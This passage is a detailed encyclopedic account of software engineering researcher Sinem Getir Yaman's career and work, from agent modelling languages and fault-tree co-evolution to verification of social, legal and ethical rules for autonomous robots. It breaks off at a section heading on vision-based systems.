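# The career and research of Sinem Getir Yaman

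## Career and positions, 2011 to 2026

Sinem Getir Yaman is a software engineering researcher at the University of York in England. Her best-known work concerns rules for autonomous agents, which are robots or programs that act without step-by-step human control. The rules specify how an agent should respect social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural (SLEEC) norms, and Getir Yaman and her colleagues write them in a form that software can check for mistakes. Before this, she worked in Turkey and Germany, first on a language for designing software agents and then on ways to check software that keeps changing.

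She published as Sinem Getir up to 2020 and as Sinem Getir Yaman from 2021, according to *Sinem Getir*, her entry in the computer science bibliography dblp. The University of York's *Staff Spotlight* (2025), an interview with her, hyphenates the surname as Getir-Yaman. By September 2024 dblp listed 28 of her journal, conference and workshop papers, and she was first author of 13. The first author has usually done most of the work, so the count gives a rough idea of how much of the research she led.

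### The basic ideas

Formal verification uses mathematics to establish whether a model of a system has a stated property. A tester tries a program on chosen inputs and may miss the one that breaks it, whereas formal verification covers every behaviour the model allows. It can still miss faults in anything the model leaves out.

Model checking is a form of automatic formal verification in which a program explores a model's possible behaviours to check whether they satisfy a given property. If one of them violates the property, the program can usually return it as a counterexample for the engineer to study. Large models remain hard to check because the number of behaviours grows very fast as a model gains parts.

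A Markov chain is a model that moves between states with fixed probabilities that depend only on the current state. Suppose a robot arm, on each attempt, grips a part with probability 0.90, drops it and tries again with probability 0.08, and jams with probability 0.02. The chance *p* that it ever jams satisfies *p* = 0.02 + 0.08*p*, so *p* is about 0.022. Probabilistic model checking does this kind of calculation for far larger models.

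Getir Yaman's first research project and her work at York each produced a domain-specific language, which is a small formal language made for one kind of task, as SQL is for querying databases. The narrow vocabulary of such languages suits people who know the subject well but have little programming experience.

### Ege University and a language for software agents

Her earliest papers list her affiliation as the International Computer Institute of Ege University in Izmir, Turkey. She worked there with Geylani Kardas and Moharram Challenger on software agents for the semantic web, a version of the web in which pages and services carry descriptions that programs can interpret. An agent might search for an online service, negotiate its use and run it on behalf of a person or company. Systems of several agents working together, called multi-agent systems, are hard to program by hand.

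The group developed the Semantic web Enabled Agent Modeling Language (SEA_ML), in which developers can draw a design without first committing to an existing agent platform such as JADE or JACK. *The GMF-based syntax tool of a DSML* (2011), with Getir as first author, introduced the graphical editor. In 2012, *SEA_L*, by Demirkol, Challenger and colleagues, described a textual language for the same kind of system. Getir was third of the paper's six authors.

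*On the Use of a Domain-Specific Modeling Language* (Challenger, Demirkol and colleagues, 2014), on which Getir was again third of six authors, gives the fullest account of what a developer could specify. The paper splits the language into eight viewpoints, each a partial diagram of the system. One viewpoint covers the organisation the agents belong to, and another covers the inside of a single agent. There the developer can choose a reactive agent, which responds to what it currently perceives, or one that holds beliefs, sets goals and picks plans to reach them. A plan breaks down into tasks, and tasks into single actions such as sending a message. Other viewpoints cover roles, messages between agents, the environment, and ontologies, which are the formal vocabularies agents use to interpret data.

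The environment viewpoint separates facts from beliefs. In an example from Challenger and colleagues, an agent records a temperature of 30°C. If the temperature then falls to 15°C and the agent does not update its record, its belief no longer matches the fact. The eighth viewpoint, which set SEA_ML apart from most earlier agent languages, describes how an agent interacts with a web service. A specialised matchmaker agent keeps a list of available services and compares it with what other agents need.

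*The Formal Semantics of a Domain-Specific Modeling Language* (Getir, Challenger and Kardas, 2014) defines rules that were missing from the diagramming language SEA_ML. SEA_ML's metamodel, which lists the concepts and the permitted links between them, allows one organisation to contain another, but that link alone does not stop a developer from drawing an organisation that contains itself. The paper's static rules forbid an organisation from containing itself, whether directly or through a loop, and require a multi-agent system to have at least two agents. Other rules govern the order of events. An agent must find a service before it can agree terms with it, and must agree terms before it can run it.

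The team wrote these rules in Alloy, a specification language based on first-order and relational logic. Alloy's analyser turns a question about a model into a satisfiability problem, a search for values that make a set of logical conditions all true. To check a property, the analyser looks for a counterexample among all models up to a size the user sets. If it finds none, the property holds up to that size but may still fail in larger models.

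One property required that if an agent has a plan for agreeing terms with a service, a plan for finding services also exists, and that a plan for running a service exists only if a plan for agreeing terms does. With up to 25 elements of each kind, the analyser took under a second and a half and found no counterexample, but at 50 it ran out of memory. Another property required every web service to be inside an environment. It passed at sizes 5, 10 and 15 but failed at 20, so passing at small sizes did not guarantee that a property held at larger ones. Getir and colleagues rewrote the property and reported no counterexample in a larger search. The printed version seems to contain a mistake, because read literally it requires every web service to be outside an environment.

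Scale was the bigger problem. With one of the ordering rules in its original form, the analyser ran out of memory after three hours at size 4. The same example ran for a month on a better machine without producing an answer. The team had to restate the rule using relations between two things instead of three before they could run their checks.

Getir and colleagues demonstrated the rules on a small model of an electronic barter system, which they specified by hand. In the example, a car manufacturer wants to trade spare parts for employee health insurance, and a manager agent looks for a service to match the two sides. The team's description left out the matchmaker agent, and the analyser added one because the rules required it. When a second agent joined, the rules prevented it from agreeing terms or running a service until it had found a service. The team considered it a drawback that Alloy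 gives no reason when it fails to build a model, so the designer has to find the conflict.

The article grew out of the same work as her Ege thesis, *Semantics of a domain-specific modeling language for semantic web enabled multi-agent systems* (Getir, 2012). The library record of the thesis does not name the degree, but it was very probably her master's, since a later university page lists an M.Sc. and she finished her doctorate in 2021. The SLEEC research used the same approach a decade later, with experts writing rules in a small language and a solver looking for conflicts among them.

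### Stuttgart, Berlin and the testing workshops

By the autumn of 2013 she had joined the group of Lars Grunske, a software engineering researcher who became her most frequent senior co-author in Germany. *Co-Evolution of Software Architecture and Fault Tree Models*, which she published with van Hoorn and colleagues at a workshop in Miami on 29 September 2013, lists her and Grunske under Reliable Software Systems at the University of Stuttgart. *A Generic Framework for Analyzing Model Co-Evolution*, her 2014 paper with Rindt and Kehrer, also gives the Stuttgart address. The German Research Foundation funded that work under a programme on managing software evolution.

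The article on SEA_ML's semantics, published in July 2014, still gave her address as Ege. The journal had received the manuscript in November 2012, so the address probably dates from submission. That would place her move to Germany between late 2012 and September 2013.

No source gives a date for her next move, from Stuttgart to Humboldt University in Berlin. The university's *Sinem Getir* page is out of date and still lists her as a doctoral student in software engineering with an M.Sc. She completed her doctorate there in 2021 with the thesis *Quantitative Modeling and Verification of Evolving Software*, on calculating the reliability of software as it changes. She and Grunske were still publishing together that year.

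During her doctorate she also helped run A-TEST, a yearly workshop on automating the design, selection and evaluation of software tests. dblp lists her as an editor of the proceedings for four editions in a row, a job that workshop organisers normally do. She edited the proceedings of the 2018 edition, held in Florida, and the 2019 edition, held in Tallinn, with Tanja Vos and Wishnu Prasetya. In 2020, when the workshop moved online, she was first-named editor alongside Phu Nguyen, and in 2021 she was the first of four. She also co-wrote a short report in 2020 on the workshop's first ten editions.

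### York

No source gives the date she started at York. dblp lists no publications by her in 2022, and her first papers with York co-authors date from 2023, the earliest a preprint from February. This suggests that she moved between her 2021 doctorate and early 2023, but the evidence is indirect because co-authors can work at different universities. She was certainly part of York's research by 15 January 2024, when a funded project began that ran until 31 July 2025. The University of York research database names her as a co-investigator on that project.

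Her biography on the University of York's *Our team* page describes her as a postdoctoral researcher in both the Department of Computer Science and the Centre for Assuring Autonomy. The department's staff list gives her title as Research Associate, a common British title for a postdoctoral researcher. She was also a co-investigator on a grant, sharing formal responsibility for it, which many people at that grade do not do.

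According to the biography, she has also worked with NASA's Ames Research Center on vision-based systems. In November 2025 she told the University of York interviewer that she had recently started on the Safety and Security of AI Network (SSAIN), a publicly funded project. Her page on Researchr, a conference website, also lists her as affiliated with York and as an organiser of the 2026 RSSR workshop.

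The Centre for Assuring Autonomy grew out of the University of York's Assuring Autonomy International Programme. Assurance, in this field, means using evidence to justify confidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. John McDermid, a York professor who had worked on the safety of software-controlled systems for decades, began leading the programme in January 2018 with support from the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British charity that funds safety research. Ana MacIntosh managed the programme's delivery until 2024. The Centre's name was in use by 4 July 2024, the date of the University of York's *Spotlight profile* (2024) of Simon Burton, the Centre's business lead. A job advertisement that autumn, the University of York's *Research Associate in Safe and Human-Centred AI* (2024), placed the Centre in the Department of Computer Science and described it as building on the programme's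 work.

Lloyd's Register Foundation, the funder, treats the earlier programme and the Centre as one continuous partnership. Its *Centre for Assuring Autonomy* page lists a duration of 2017 to 2028 and a grant of £13.9 million, but the Foundation also describes the Centre there as a £10 million partnership, as does the University of York on its page of the same name. York puts the earlier programme at £12 million. These figures probably cover different periods or contributors, but neither institution explains how they fit together. By May 2025, the Centre had 11 academic staff and 15 postdoctoral researchers, according to MacIntosh in a University of York (2025) interview.

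Radu Calinescu and Ana Cavalcanti, both Professors of Computer Science at York, are among four people who recur in Getir Yaman's work from 2023 onwards. Calinescu leads a team on the formal verification of autonomous and AI systems. He was a technical co-lead of the Assuring Autonomy programme and the principal investigator of the project that began in January 2024. Cavalcanti works on formal methods for robotics. She and Calinescu supervise a doctoral student, Annabelle Partis, who studies how robots can keep to SLEEC requirements under uncertainty.

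Marsha Chechik is a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who specialises in software modelling and verification. Getir Yaman's papers with Chechik list Nick Feng first, Lina Marsso second and Getir Yaman third, so they count as research she contributed to rather than led. Beverley Townsend, a researcher in law and ethics, was a co-investigator on the January 2024 project with Cavalcanti and Getir Yaman, and has written about SLEEC requirements with both the York computer scientists and Chechik's group.

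## Doctoral research on checking software that changes

In Stuttgart and Berlin, Getir Yaman studied how to keep a safety or reliability analysis correct while the system keeps changing. Such an analysis holds for only one version of the system. Once engineers add a sensor, or customers start to use a service differently, the old result may be wrong, and repeating the whole analysis after every change takes a lot of work. Between 2013 and 2018, she and her colleagues worked mainly on co-evolution, which here meant updating the safety model whenever the design changed. In her doctoral thesis, she looked for a way to redo the calculation with less work.

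### Fault trees

A fault tree is a diagram showing which combinations of component failures cause a system failure. The hazard is at the top, and basic events, such as a sensor error, are at the bottom, each with a probability. Gates connect the levels. The output of an OR gate occurs if any of its inputs occurs, and the output of an AND gate occurs only if all of them do.

Suppose a crane has two position sensors, and each gives a wrong reading on 1% of moves, independently of the other. If either error can send the crane the wrong way, the tree needs an OR gate, and the risk is 1 − 0.99², or about 2%. If the second sensor is a backup and the crane goes wrong only when both fail, the tree needs an AND gate, and the risk is 0.01², or 0.01%. A team that adds the second sensor but doesn't update its one-sensor tree will overstate the risk a hundredfold if the sensor is a backup, or understate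 it by about half if the crane depends on both.

Several earlier methods generate the tree from a design that engineers have annotated with failure information. In their 2013 case study, Getir and colleagues objected that this only moves the consistency problem inside a single model.

### The pick-and-place factory

The 2013 study followed a laboratory plant that imitates an industrial one, moving work pieces between stations. Its first version had a stack, a crane, an output slide and nine sensors, and handled only metal pieces. Other engineers had already documented 14 scenarios for the plant's development. Getir and colleagues picked the 11 that mattered for safety, including the initial version, and built the architecture models and fault trees by hand.

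Some changes were easy to carry over. When sensors less affected by dirt replaced the crane's five position sensors, the tree kept its shape and only the probabilities fell. In a variant that kept the old sensors alongside the new ones, the tree gained five AND gates.

Other changes had delayed or indirect effects. One version added a sensor to distinguish metal pieces from black plastic ones, but the plant treated both the same way, so the fault tree did not change. The next version added a stamp for metal pieces only. A wrong reading could now lead the plant to stamp the wrong piece, and this new hazard needed a second fault tree. Later, when the plant gained devices to push pieces off a conveyor belt, the team had to add events about faults in the belt, although the belt had not changed. Getir and colleagues concluded that software could not fully automate co-evolution, because some of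 these decisions need a person who understands the plant.

*Supporting Semi-Automatic Co-Evolution of Architecture and Fault Tree Models* (Getir, Grunske and colleagues, 2018) added a twelfth version and measured how closely the two models changed together. The six authors are listed alphabetically, so the fact that she is listed first is weak evidence that she led the paper.

Across the 12 versions, the number of new component types correlated almost perfectly with the number of new error types (0.96), but only 17% of the new component types had a link to a new error type. The initial version, where everything was new, accounted for 8 of the 19 component types and 5 of the 7 error types, which probably explains much of the correlation. The pattern was clearer for individual parts, as 75% of the 49 parts added inside larger components had a link to a new error, and for all 11 parts removed,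 the linked error disappeared too. In this plant, at least, deletions were much easier to predict than additions.

### How CoWolf proposes a matching change

Since a person had to stay involved, the group built a tool that makes suggestions. In *CoWolf*, Getir, Grunske and colleagues (2015) presented it as a general framework for models that must change together. Getir was first author, but they thanked 12 people for developing the tool, three of them co-authors, so the software was a team product. According to the CoWolf website, the tool is a plug-in for the programming environment Eclipse, and developers can extend it to other kinds of model.

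The method depends on trace links, stored records that connect a component in the architecture to its possible errors and failures in the safety model. After an engineer edits one model, CoWolf uses a program called SiLift to compare the old and new versions and list the differences as operations, such as "create component". CoWolf can then recommend changes to the other model from a catalogue of transformation rules. Each rule has a pattern that must be present, a set of elements to create or delete, and sometimes a pattern that blocks the rule. For example, one rule applies when a component has a linked error but no basic event in a fault tree, and it creates the missing event. The engineer chooses among the suggestions and fills in details such as names.

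The 2018 paper works through the addition of a sensor that detects when the crane has reached the stamp:

1. The engineer creates the sensor in the architecture model.
2. A second rule connects it to the other components, creating the necessary ports at the same time.
3. A rule that spans both models creates a possible error for the sensor and a trace link between the two.
4. Another such rule creates the basic event "sensor error for position of stamp". The engineer has to decide which fault tree it belongs in.
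5. The engineer attaches the event to the existing OR gate that collects the crane's other sensor errors.

For the 2018 study, Getir and colleagues wrote 42 rules for editing the architecture, 57 for editing fault trees and 16 that involve both. Some of the 16 add missing events or delete ones that no longer belong to any component. Others create or remove trace links, or pass a failure from a part to the component that contains it.

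### What the rules saved

To test the rules, Getir and colleagues counted the edits needed for each of the 11 steps between successive versions of the plant. A step took an average of 365 edits when each edit could add or delete only one element or link, 117 with operations like those in an ordinary visual editor, and 55 with the new rules. The rules reduced the number of edits per step by an average of 84.5% compared with the basic edits and 52% compared with the visual editor. The comparison with the visual editor is more useful, since few engineers would build a model one link at a time.

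The reduction compared with the visual editor ranged from 44% to 60%. It was near the bottom of that range for the plastic-detecting sensor, where the count fell only from 9 to 5. The fault trees did not change in that step, so the 16 rules that span both models did not apply.

The rules could express all 11 steps, which the team took as evidence that the set was complete for this plant. This is weak evidence, because they had designed the rules around the same plant. Only 7 of the 16 spanning rules were used, and the rule that creates an error together with its trace link accounted for 88 of their 186 uses. The steps were also a little artificial. One added backup sensors to the crane and the next removed them, because later versions built on the design without backups. Leaving out both steps lowers the saving over the visual editor only from 52% to 51%.

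A bigger limitation is that no engineers took part in the test. The edit counts exclude the time a person would spend reading suggestions and choosing between them, and a wrong choice could still produce a wrong fault tree. Getir and colleagues acknowledged that they had measured effort only indirectly, on one laboratory plant, and that the rules did not determine which change a developer should apply. They planned to rank the options using records of past decisions.

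### Recalculating only what changed

After a model is updated, the calculation must be run again, and the 2018 paper named doing this efficiently as the next step. By then Getir Yaman was already working on it for her thesis. HU Berlin's *Probevortrag Dissertation* (2019), the abstract of a talk she gave shortly before submitting the thesis, explains that probabilistic models usually start from estimates made at design time, which engineers must check once the system is running. The true values also change over time, so the model needs constant updates.

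The usual way to analyse a Markov chain is to write an equation for each state and solve the equations together as a matrix. The robot arm in the previous section needed one equation, but a large system may need millions. Changing one probability can affect the answer for every state that can lead to that point, and the matrix does not show which part of the software is involved. Adding a component also adds rows and columns. Getir Yaman argued in her 2021 thesis, *Quantitative Modeling and Verification of Evolving Software*, that earlier incremental methods had not yet brought substantial improvements for structural changes like this.

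She used stochastic regular expressions instead. A stochastic regular expression compactly describes which sequences of actions are possible, much as an ordinary regular expression does for text, but it also gives probabilities to choices and repetitions. It can be drawn as a tree, with single actions as the leaves and an operation at each branching point.

Take the simplest question, the chance that everything finishes without a failure. If two parts have reliabilities *r* and *s*, the operations combine them as follows:

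- **Sequence** (one part, then the other): *r* × *s*.
- **Choice** (the first part with probability *p*, otherwise the second): *p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × *s*.
- **Repetition** (before each round, continue with probability *f*, otherwise stop): (1 − *f*) / (1 − *f* × *r*).

Each result depends only on the branches directly below it, so after a local change the program has to recalculate only the points between the change and the top of the tree. It can reuse stored results for everything else.

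In an invented example, a request goes to component A with probability 0.7 or to component B with probability 0.3, and then to component C. Their reliabilities are 0.99, 0.95 and 0.98. The choice between A and B has reliability 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.978, and the whole system has 0.978 × 0.98 = 0.958. If engineers improve B to 0.97, the choice rises to 0.984 and the system to 0.964. C's value stays at 0.98, so the program can reuse it. This saves almost no computation with three components, but C could stand for a subsystem with thousands of parts, which the program would not need to analyse again.

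Structural changes work the same way. Suppose the engineers now add a component D, with reliability 0.99, after B. The reliability of the B branch becomes 0.97 × 0.99 = 0.960, that of the choice becomes 0.981 and that of the system becomes 0.961. A and C again keep their stored values.

How much this saves depends on the shape of the tree. In a balanced tree with 1,024 actions, only 10 of the 1,023 operations lie between any one action and the top. In a lopsided tree, a change at the deepest point could force the program to redo all 1,023. The method also saves little when many parts change at once, or when one changed component appears in hundreds of places. It is poorly suited to some Markov chains with many overlapping loops, because the equivalent expression can be far larger than the chain.

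With Esteban Pavese and Lars Grunske, she developed a model checking algorithm for these expressions, published in *Fundamenta Informaticae* (Getir Yaman, Pavese and Grunske, 2021). It checks properties written in a probabilistic version of ACTL*, a logic for statements about sequences of actions. One such property is that a reply eventually follows a request with probability at least 0.95. The algorithm can check a property on one component and reuse the answer when checking the whole system. In the thesis she added operations for editing the tree, along with common patterns of change that allow efficient rechecking.

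The evidence on speed is more limited than the evidence on co-evolution. In what they called a preliminary evaluation, Getir Yaman and colleagues timed the part of the algorithm that calculates reachability, the chance that the system ever reaches a given outcome. The abstracts of the article and the thesis include no figure for the time saved.

### What the methods assume

Both lines of work take the probabilities as given, so a wrong probability can produce a wrong result even if every step of the calculation is correct. Suppose that in the example above, before any improvements, 60% of requests actually go to B instead of 30%. The system's reliability is then 0.947, not 0.958, so about 53 requests in every thousand fail instead of 42.

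Measuring the running system helps, but rare failures take a long time to appear. A component that fails once in 10,000 requests has about a 90% chance of handling its first 1,000 without failing, which would make its measured failure rate zero. At York, Getir Yaman later worked with models whose probabilities come from the measured errors of a neural network.

The example also gives C a single reliability, whichever component handled the request first. If C fails more often on B's output, engineers need a separate copy of C in each branch, which makes the tree larger and leaves less to reuse. Fault trees have a similar weakness. The 0.01% risk for the crane with a backup sensor holds only if the two sensors fail independently, but a shared power supply could make both fail at once.

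## Social, legal and ethical rules for autonomous agents

At York, Getir Yaman turned to normative requirements, which come from a norm or value and not from a system's technical function. Most people would agree that a care robot should respect its user's autonomy, but an engineer cannot program "respect autonomy" without knowing what the robot should do when a user who has fallen doesn't want it to call for help, and how long it should accept that refusal.

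In *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (2022), her colleagues Townsend, Paterson and others had already proposed a five-stage process for turning principles into instructions. Getir Yaman was not one of the eight authors. Stakeholders first agree which principles matter for the agent, then match each one to something the agent can do or detect. They often need a concrete proxy for the principle; for example, asking for the user's assent can stand in for autonomy. They then write simple rules, look for concerns and conflicts, and add exceptions. Townsend and colleagues called this a proof of concept and stressed that applying a principle always takes judgement.

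Each SLEEC rule states how an agent must respond to a particular event. Getir Yaman's main contribution was to make these rules checkable. *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account. She is the first of its six authors, and the contribution statement lists her work on the method, the software and the first draft. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a British public funder, paid for the work through the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Node in Resilience project. Cavalcanti and Ribeiro also had their own grants, including one from the Royal Academy of Engineering.

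### How a rule works

The rule language first appeared in a short 2023 conference paper, and the SLEEC Project's publication list shows Getir Yaman as the first of the paper's five authors. The York group designed the wording with lawyers, ethicists, sociologists and psychologists, who found it easier to read than "if-then-else" when a rule had several exceptions.

Whoever writes the rules first lists what the agent can do and detect. An event happens at a particular moment, such as a request to open the curtains. A measure is a value the agent can look up, such as the room temperature or how distressed the user is. One rule for a robot that helps people dress has these parts:

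| Part | Wording | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Event | `when CurtainOpenRqt` | The user asks for the curtains to be opened. |
| Response and time limit | `then CurtainsOpened within 60 seconds` | The robot must open them within a minute. |
| First defeater | `unless userUnderDressed then RefuseRequest within 30 seconds` | If the user is not fully dressed, the robot must refuse. |
| Second defeater | `unless userDistressed > medium then CurtainsOpened within 60 seconds` | If the user is very distressed, the robot must open them after all. |

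A defeater is an "unless" clause that cancels or replaces the rule's normal response. If several apply, the last one takes priority, so this robot opens the curtains for someone who is both undressed and very distressed.

A rule can also attach a condition to its event. For example, another rule for this robot sets a time limit for dressing only if the user is underdressed when dressing starts. An "otherwise" clause gives a fallback if the agent misses a time limit. A rule can forbid an action, but only for a stated period, because an open-ended ban would permanently disable that ability. The agent checks the measures a rule needs when the event happens, so later changes in them do not affect the response.

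### Checking rules in pairs

The software translates each rule into tock-CSP, a process algebra (a mathematical notation for the sequences of events a system can go through). An event called *tock* marks each passing second. Each rule becomes a process that imposes no limits until its triggering event occurs, and from then on allows only behaviour that fits the required response.

The model checker FDR compares two rules by running their processes in parallel, with each shared event happening in both at once. The rules conflict if the combined process can reach a state where nothing can happen or only time can pass.

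Getir Yaman and colleagues give the example of a firefighting drone. One rule requires it to fly home within a minute if its battery is critical and the temperature is below 25°C. Another forbids it to fly home for five minutes after it sounds its alarm. FDR found that the rules conflict if the alarm sounds 13 seconds after the battery warning, because the deadline for flying home arrives 47 seconds later, while the drone is still forbidden to do so.

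FDR also checks for redundant rules. If one rule requires the drone to sound its alarm within two seconds of starting to film near a person, a second rule that requires the alarm but sets no time limit is redundant.

Once the rules are consistent, FDR can check the agent's design against them. An engineer models the control software in RoboChart, a diagram language for robots, and a program converts the model to tock-CSP. FDR then searches for a behaviour of the design that breaks a rule. If it finds none, that result applies only to the model, as with any formal verification.

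### What the tests found

For the journal paper, five experts with backgrounds in ethics, law, psychology and engineering wrote rules for the drone and the dressing robot. The York team added some rules of its own and ran the checks.

| | Firefighting drone | Dressing robot |
|---|---|---|
| Rules from the experts | 13 | 14 |
| Rules added by the team | 4 | 7 |
| Conflicting pairs | 8 | 3 |
| Redundant pairs | 22 | 6 |
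| Rules left after revision | 9 | 16 |
| Rules checked against the design | 2 | 5 |
| Rules the design broke | 1 | 1 |

The experts confirmed that every conflict and redundancy was real, but many were not clashes of values. The dressing robot's conflicts arose mainly because experts used different names for the robot's abilities when writing the same rule. Most of the drone's redundancies arose because it could do so little that the experts wrote similar rules for it.

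The design faults were more serious. The drone's design sent it home whenever its battery was critical, although one rule required it to sound an alarm instead if a person was nearby and the temperature was high. The dressing robot's design required it to complete any call for support within a minute, but if the user abandoned dressing, a rule gave them two minutes to agree to try again before the robot could call. FDR showed that the robot could not meet both requirements if a user fell and then abandoned dressing. An expert judged the one-minute limit too strict, and the team concluded that the design should allow more time. That removes the conflict but also allows a slower call after a fall, and FDR cannot determine whether this is acceptable.

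The checks were fast enough for use during development. The dressing robot's 21 rules form 210 pairs, but only 49 pairs had abilities in common and needed checking, which took at most 38 minutes on a large server. Long time limits were a bigger problem, because every extra second adds states for FDR to explore. With all limits four times as long, the checks took more than five hours, and with limits eight times as long, the redundancy check on the full set did not finish within six hours. Getir Yaman and colleagues suggested letting one *tock* stand for a longer period where the rules allow it, but had not yet implemented this.

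*Toolkit for specification, validation and verification* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) describes SLEEC-TK, software that automates these steps. Getir Yaman is again first of six authors. The editor points out mistakes as an expert types. When the expert saves the file, the toolkit generates the tock-CSP version and the checks for every pair of overlapping rules. A second component checks a RoboChart design and lists the rules the design passes and fails. By then the team had processed 199 rules with the toolkit. People still have to write the rules, draw the design and decide how to fix each problem.

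### A smoke alarm and a fallen user

Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, show how two sensible rules can clash. Getir Yaman is not an author of this overview, but it builds on her work and cites nine papers she co-wrote. Its example is ALMI, a prototype robot that helps people with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. Two of its rules are about calling emergency support:

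- If the smoke alarm sounds, the robot must call within 2 minutes.
- If a person is on the floor, the robot must call within 4 minutes, unless the person does not assent, in which case it must not call for 4 minutes.

Suppose the user falls at minute 0 and does not assent, and the smoke alarm sounds at minute 1. The first rule requires a call by minute 3, but the second forbids one until minute 4. The same clash occurs whenever the alarm sounds less than two minutes after the fall.

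Calinescu and colleagues solve this by shortening the ban from 4 minutes to 1. The smoke rule always allows 2 minutes, so the robot has time to call after the ban ends, but the user's refusal now counts for only a minute, even when there is no fire. Adding "unless there is smoke" to the second rule would not work, because the robot looks up its measures at the moment of the fall, when there is no smoke yet.

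The second rule has another fault, which comparing it with the smoke rule would not reveal. An unconscious user cannot assent, so the robot would not call for help when they needed it most. Calinescu and colleagues changed the rule so that the ban applies only if the user is responsive. The robot then needs a way to check this, such as asking "Are you okay?" and waiting for a reply.

### Checking the whole set

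Finding a fault like this requires comparing the rules with the robot's purpose. Checking rules in pairs can also miss problems that involve three or more rules. Suppose one rule requires a robot to signal when someone asks it to open the curtains, and a second requires it to open them within 20 minutes of signalling. A third rule, to open the curtains within 30 minutes of the request, is redundant given the first two together, but not given either one alone.

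*Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) introduced N-Check to find such problems. The University of Toronto led the work, and Getir Yaman was the third of 14 authors. Funding came from York's main grant, Amazon, the Assuring Autonomy International Programme, and Canada's research council for science and engineering.

N-Check translates all the rules into first-order logic. As with Alloy in Getir Yaman's research at Ege, a solver then searches for a behaviour that meets certain conditions. The conditions depend on the type of problem:

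- **Redundancy:** the solver looks for a behaviour that breaks one rule but obeys all the others. If there is none, that rule adds nothing.
- **Conflict:** it looks for a situation in which a rule applies but other rules block its response.
- **Over-restriction:** it looks for a way to do something the agent is meant to do while obeying every rule. If there is none, the rules are too strict.
- **Insufficiency:** it looks for a way to obey every rule and still do something that people want to prevent. If there is one, the rules have a gap.

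In one example of over-restriction, a robot must call support within 10 minutes of a fall and leave the user within 15 minutes of the call. It must therefore leave within 25 minutes of the fall, so it can never stay for the intended 30.

Feng and colleagues tested N-Check on 233 rules for nine systems, including care robots, a forest-protection drone and software for monitoring drivers. They report 62 issues in their summary, but their detailed results add up to 68: 38 gaps, 20 conflicts, 8 redundancies and 2 cases of over-restriction. N-Check also raised 6 false alarms, all about gaps, so 38 of its 44 gap warnings were real. Every system had at least one gap. The people who wrote the rules had already reviewed them by hand, which suggests that missing rules are harder to notice than contradictory ones.

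To repair the rule sets, the rule writers added 52 rules, refined 20, deleted 9 and merged 6, and they also had to define 15 new events or measures. One issue was too complex to classify this way. A repaired set needs checking again because any new rule may conflict with an old one. Rechecking is quick with N-Check, which analysed each system in under a minute on a laptop.

The evidence is weakened by the lack of a control group and because the people who wrote the rules and judged the warnings were co-authors of the paper, although they did not develop N-Check. N-Check can miss some kinds of conflict, so a set of rules with no reported conflicts may still contain one. Feng and colleagues did not compare its accuracy with that of the York tool, because the two define conflicts and redundancies differently.

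Calinescu and colleagues treat the two methods as complementary. Checking rules in pairs is easy to follow, and the York experts said that dealing with many rules at once could be overwhelming. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) describes a later version of the Toronto software with a better interface and clearer diagnoses. Four people from different disciplines tried it out.

### Language models and tutorials

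The experts in the York study also wanted the software to explain what caused each conflict. FDR returns only a list of events, which is hard to interpret without training. The toolkit paper raised the possibility that large language models could help.

Feng led a first paper on using language models to turn norms into requirements, presented at the IEEE requirements engineering conference in 2024, with Getir Yaman third of 12 authors. At the same conference in 2025, Alex Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu presented a tool that uses a language model to help people understand and fix faulty rules. Language models have improved so much since 2024 that the first paper is now mainly of historical interest.

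She has also taught the methods to other researchers. Getir Yaman, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2023) gave a three-hour session at a conference on automated software engineering (*ASE 2023 Tutorial, Luxembourg*). In April 2025, Marsso, Getir Yaman and colleagues gave a two-part tutorial on SLEEC requirements at the International Conference on Software Engineering.

### Objections and work by other groups

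One objection is about who chooses the rules. Townsend and colleagues answer that dialogue with stakeholders makes the rules legitimate even if some disagreements remain, and they accept that people may have to live with some deep moral conflicts. The strength of this answer depends on the range of people who take part. The journal study involved five experts, and the paper does not say that any of them needed help with dressing. ALMI's developers did define the robot's tasks with potential users and carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona. Townsend later led a paper on resolving conflicts between norms through interaction between people and agents, with Getir Yaman third of five authors.

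An agent may also misjudge the conditions its rules mention. The language assumes that a measure is always available, but a robot may have to infer distress from a user's heart rate, face and voice. If it wrongly concludes that an undressed user is very distressed, the curtain rule requires it to open the curtains, and its design would still pass every check. Getir Yaman and colleagues planned to add probabilities to the language to represent this uncertainty.

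Consistent rules can still be bad. If a robot's only rule were to leave anyone who falls, there would be no other rule for it to conflict with. N-Check could flag the rule only if someone had listed abandoning a fallen person as a concern. Calinescu and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to know when a set of rules is sufficient, and call for agreed criteria for when to stop adding more. They also regard cancelling a project as a good outcome if its developers cannot make the agent comply.

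In 2023, another group of researchers argued that classical logic is enough to express rules of the kind Townsend and colleagues derive, and that developers can run them in existing logic programming languages such as Prolog. This would make the rules easier to adopt, since the software is widely available. Getir Yaman and colleagues chose tock-CSP because they wanted one notation for both finding conflicts between rules and checking a design against them. In their view, first-order logic would have handled only the first of these with the tools they used.

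*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) applies the rules while the system is running. It models SLEEC requirements in ASMETA, a set of tools for describing systems as abstract state machines, and cites three papers on which Getir Yaman was first author. Run-time enforcement can constrain what an agent does after deployment, whereas SLEEC-TK checks a design beforehand. Getir Yaman and colleagues had named checking an agent's decisions at run time as a longer-term goal, because developers cannot fully verify a system in advance if it keeps learning and adapting.

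## Safety of systems that learn, and her views on AI

Formal verification needs a model of the system, which is hard to write when the system includes a neural network. The network learns its behaviour from examples, so its developers cannot list in advance how it will respond to every possible camera image. In *Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) addressed this by measuring how often a network was wrong and applying probabilistic model checking to the results. The seven authors came from NASA's Ames Research Center, Carnegie Mellon University, the University of York and Boeing. Getir Yaman was the fourth author, and the central idea came from an earlier paper she did not co-write, so she contributed to this research rather than led it.

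### Replacing the camera with a table

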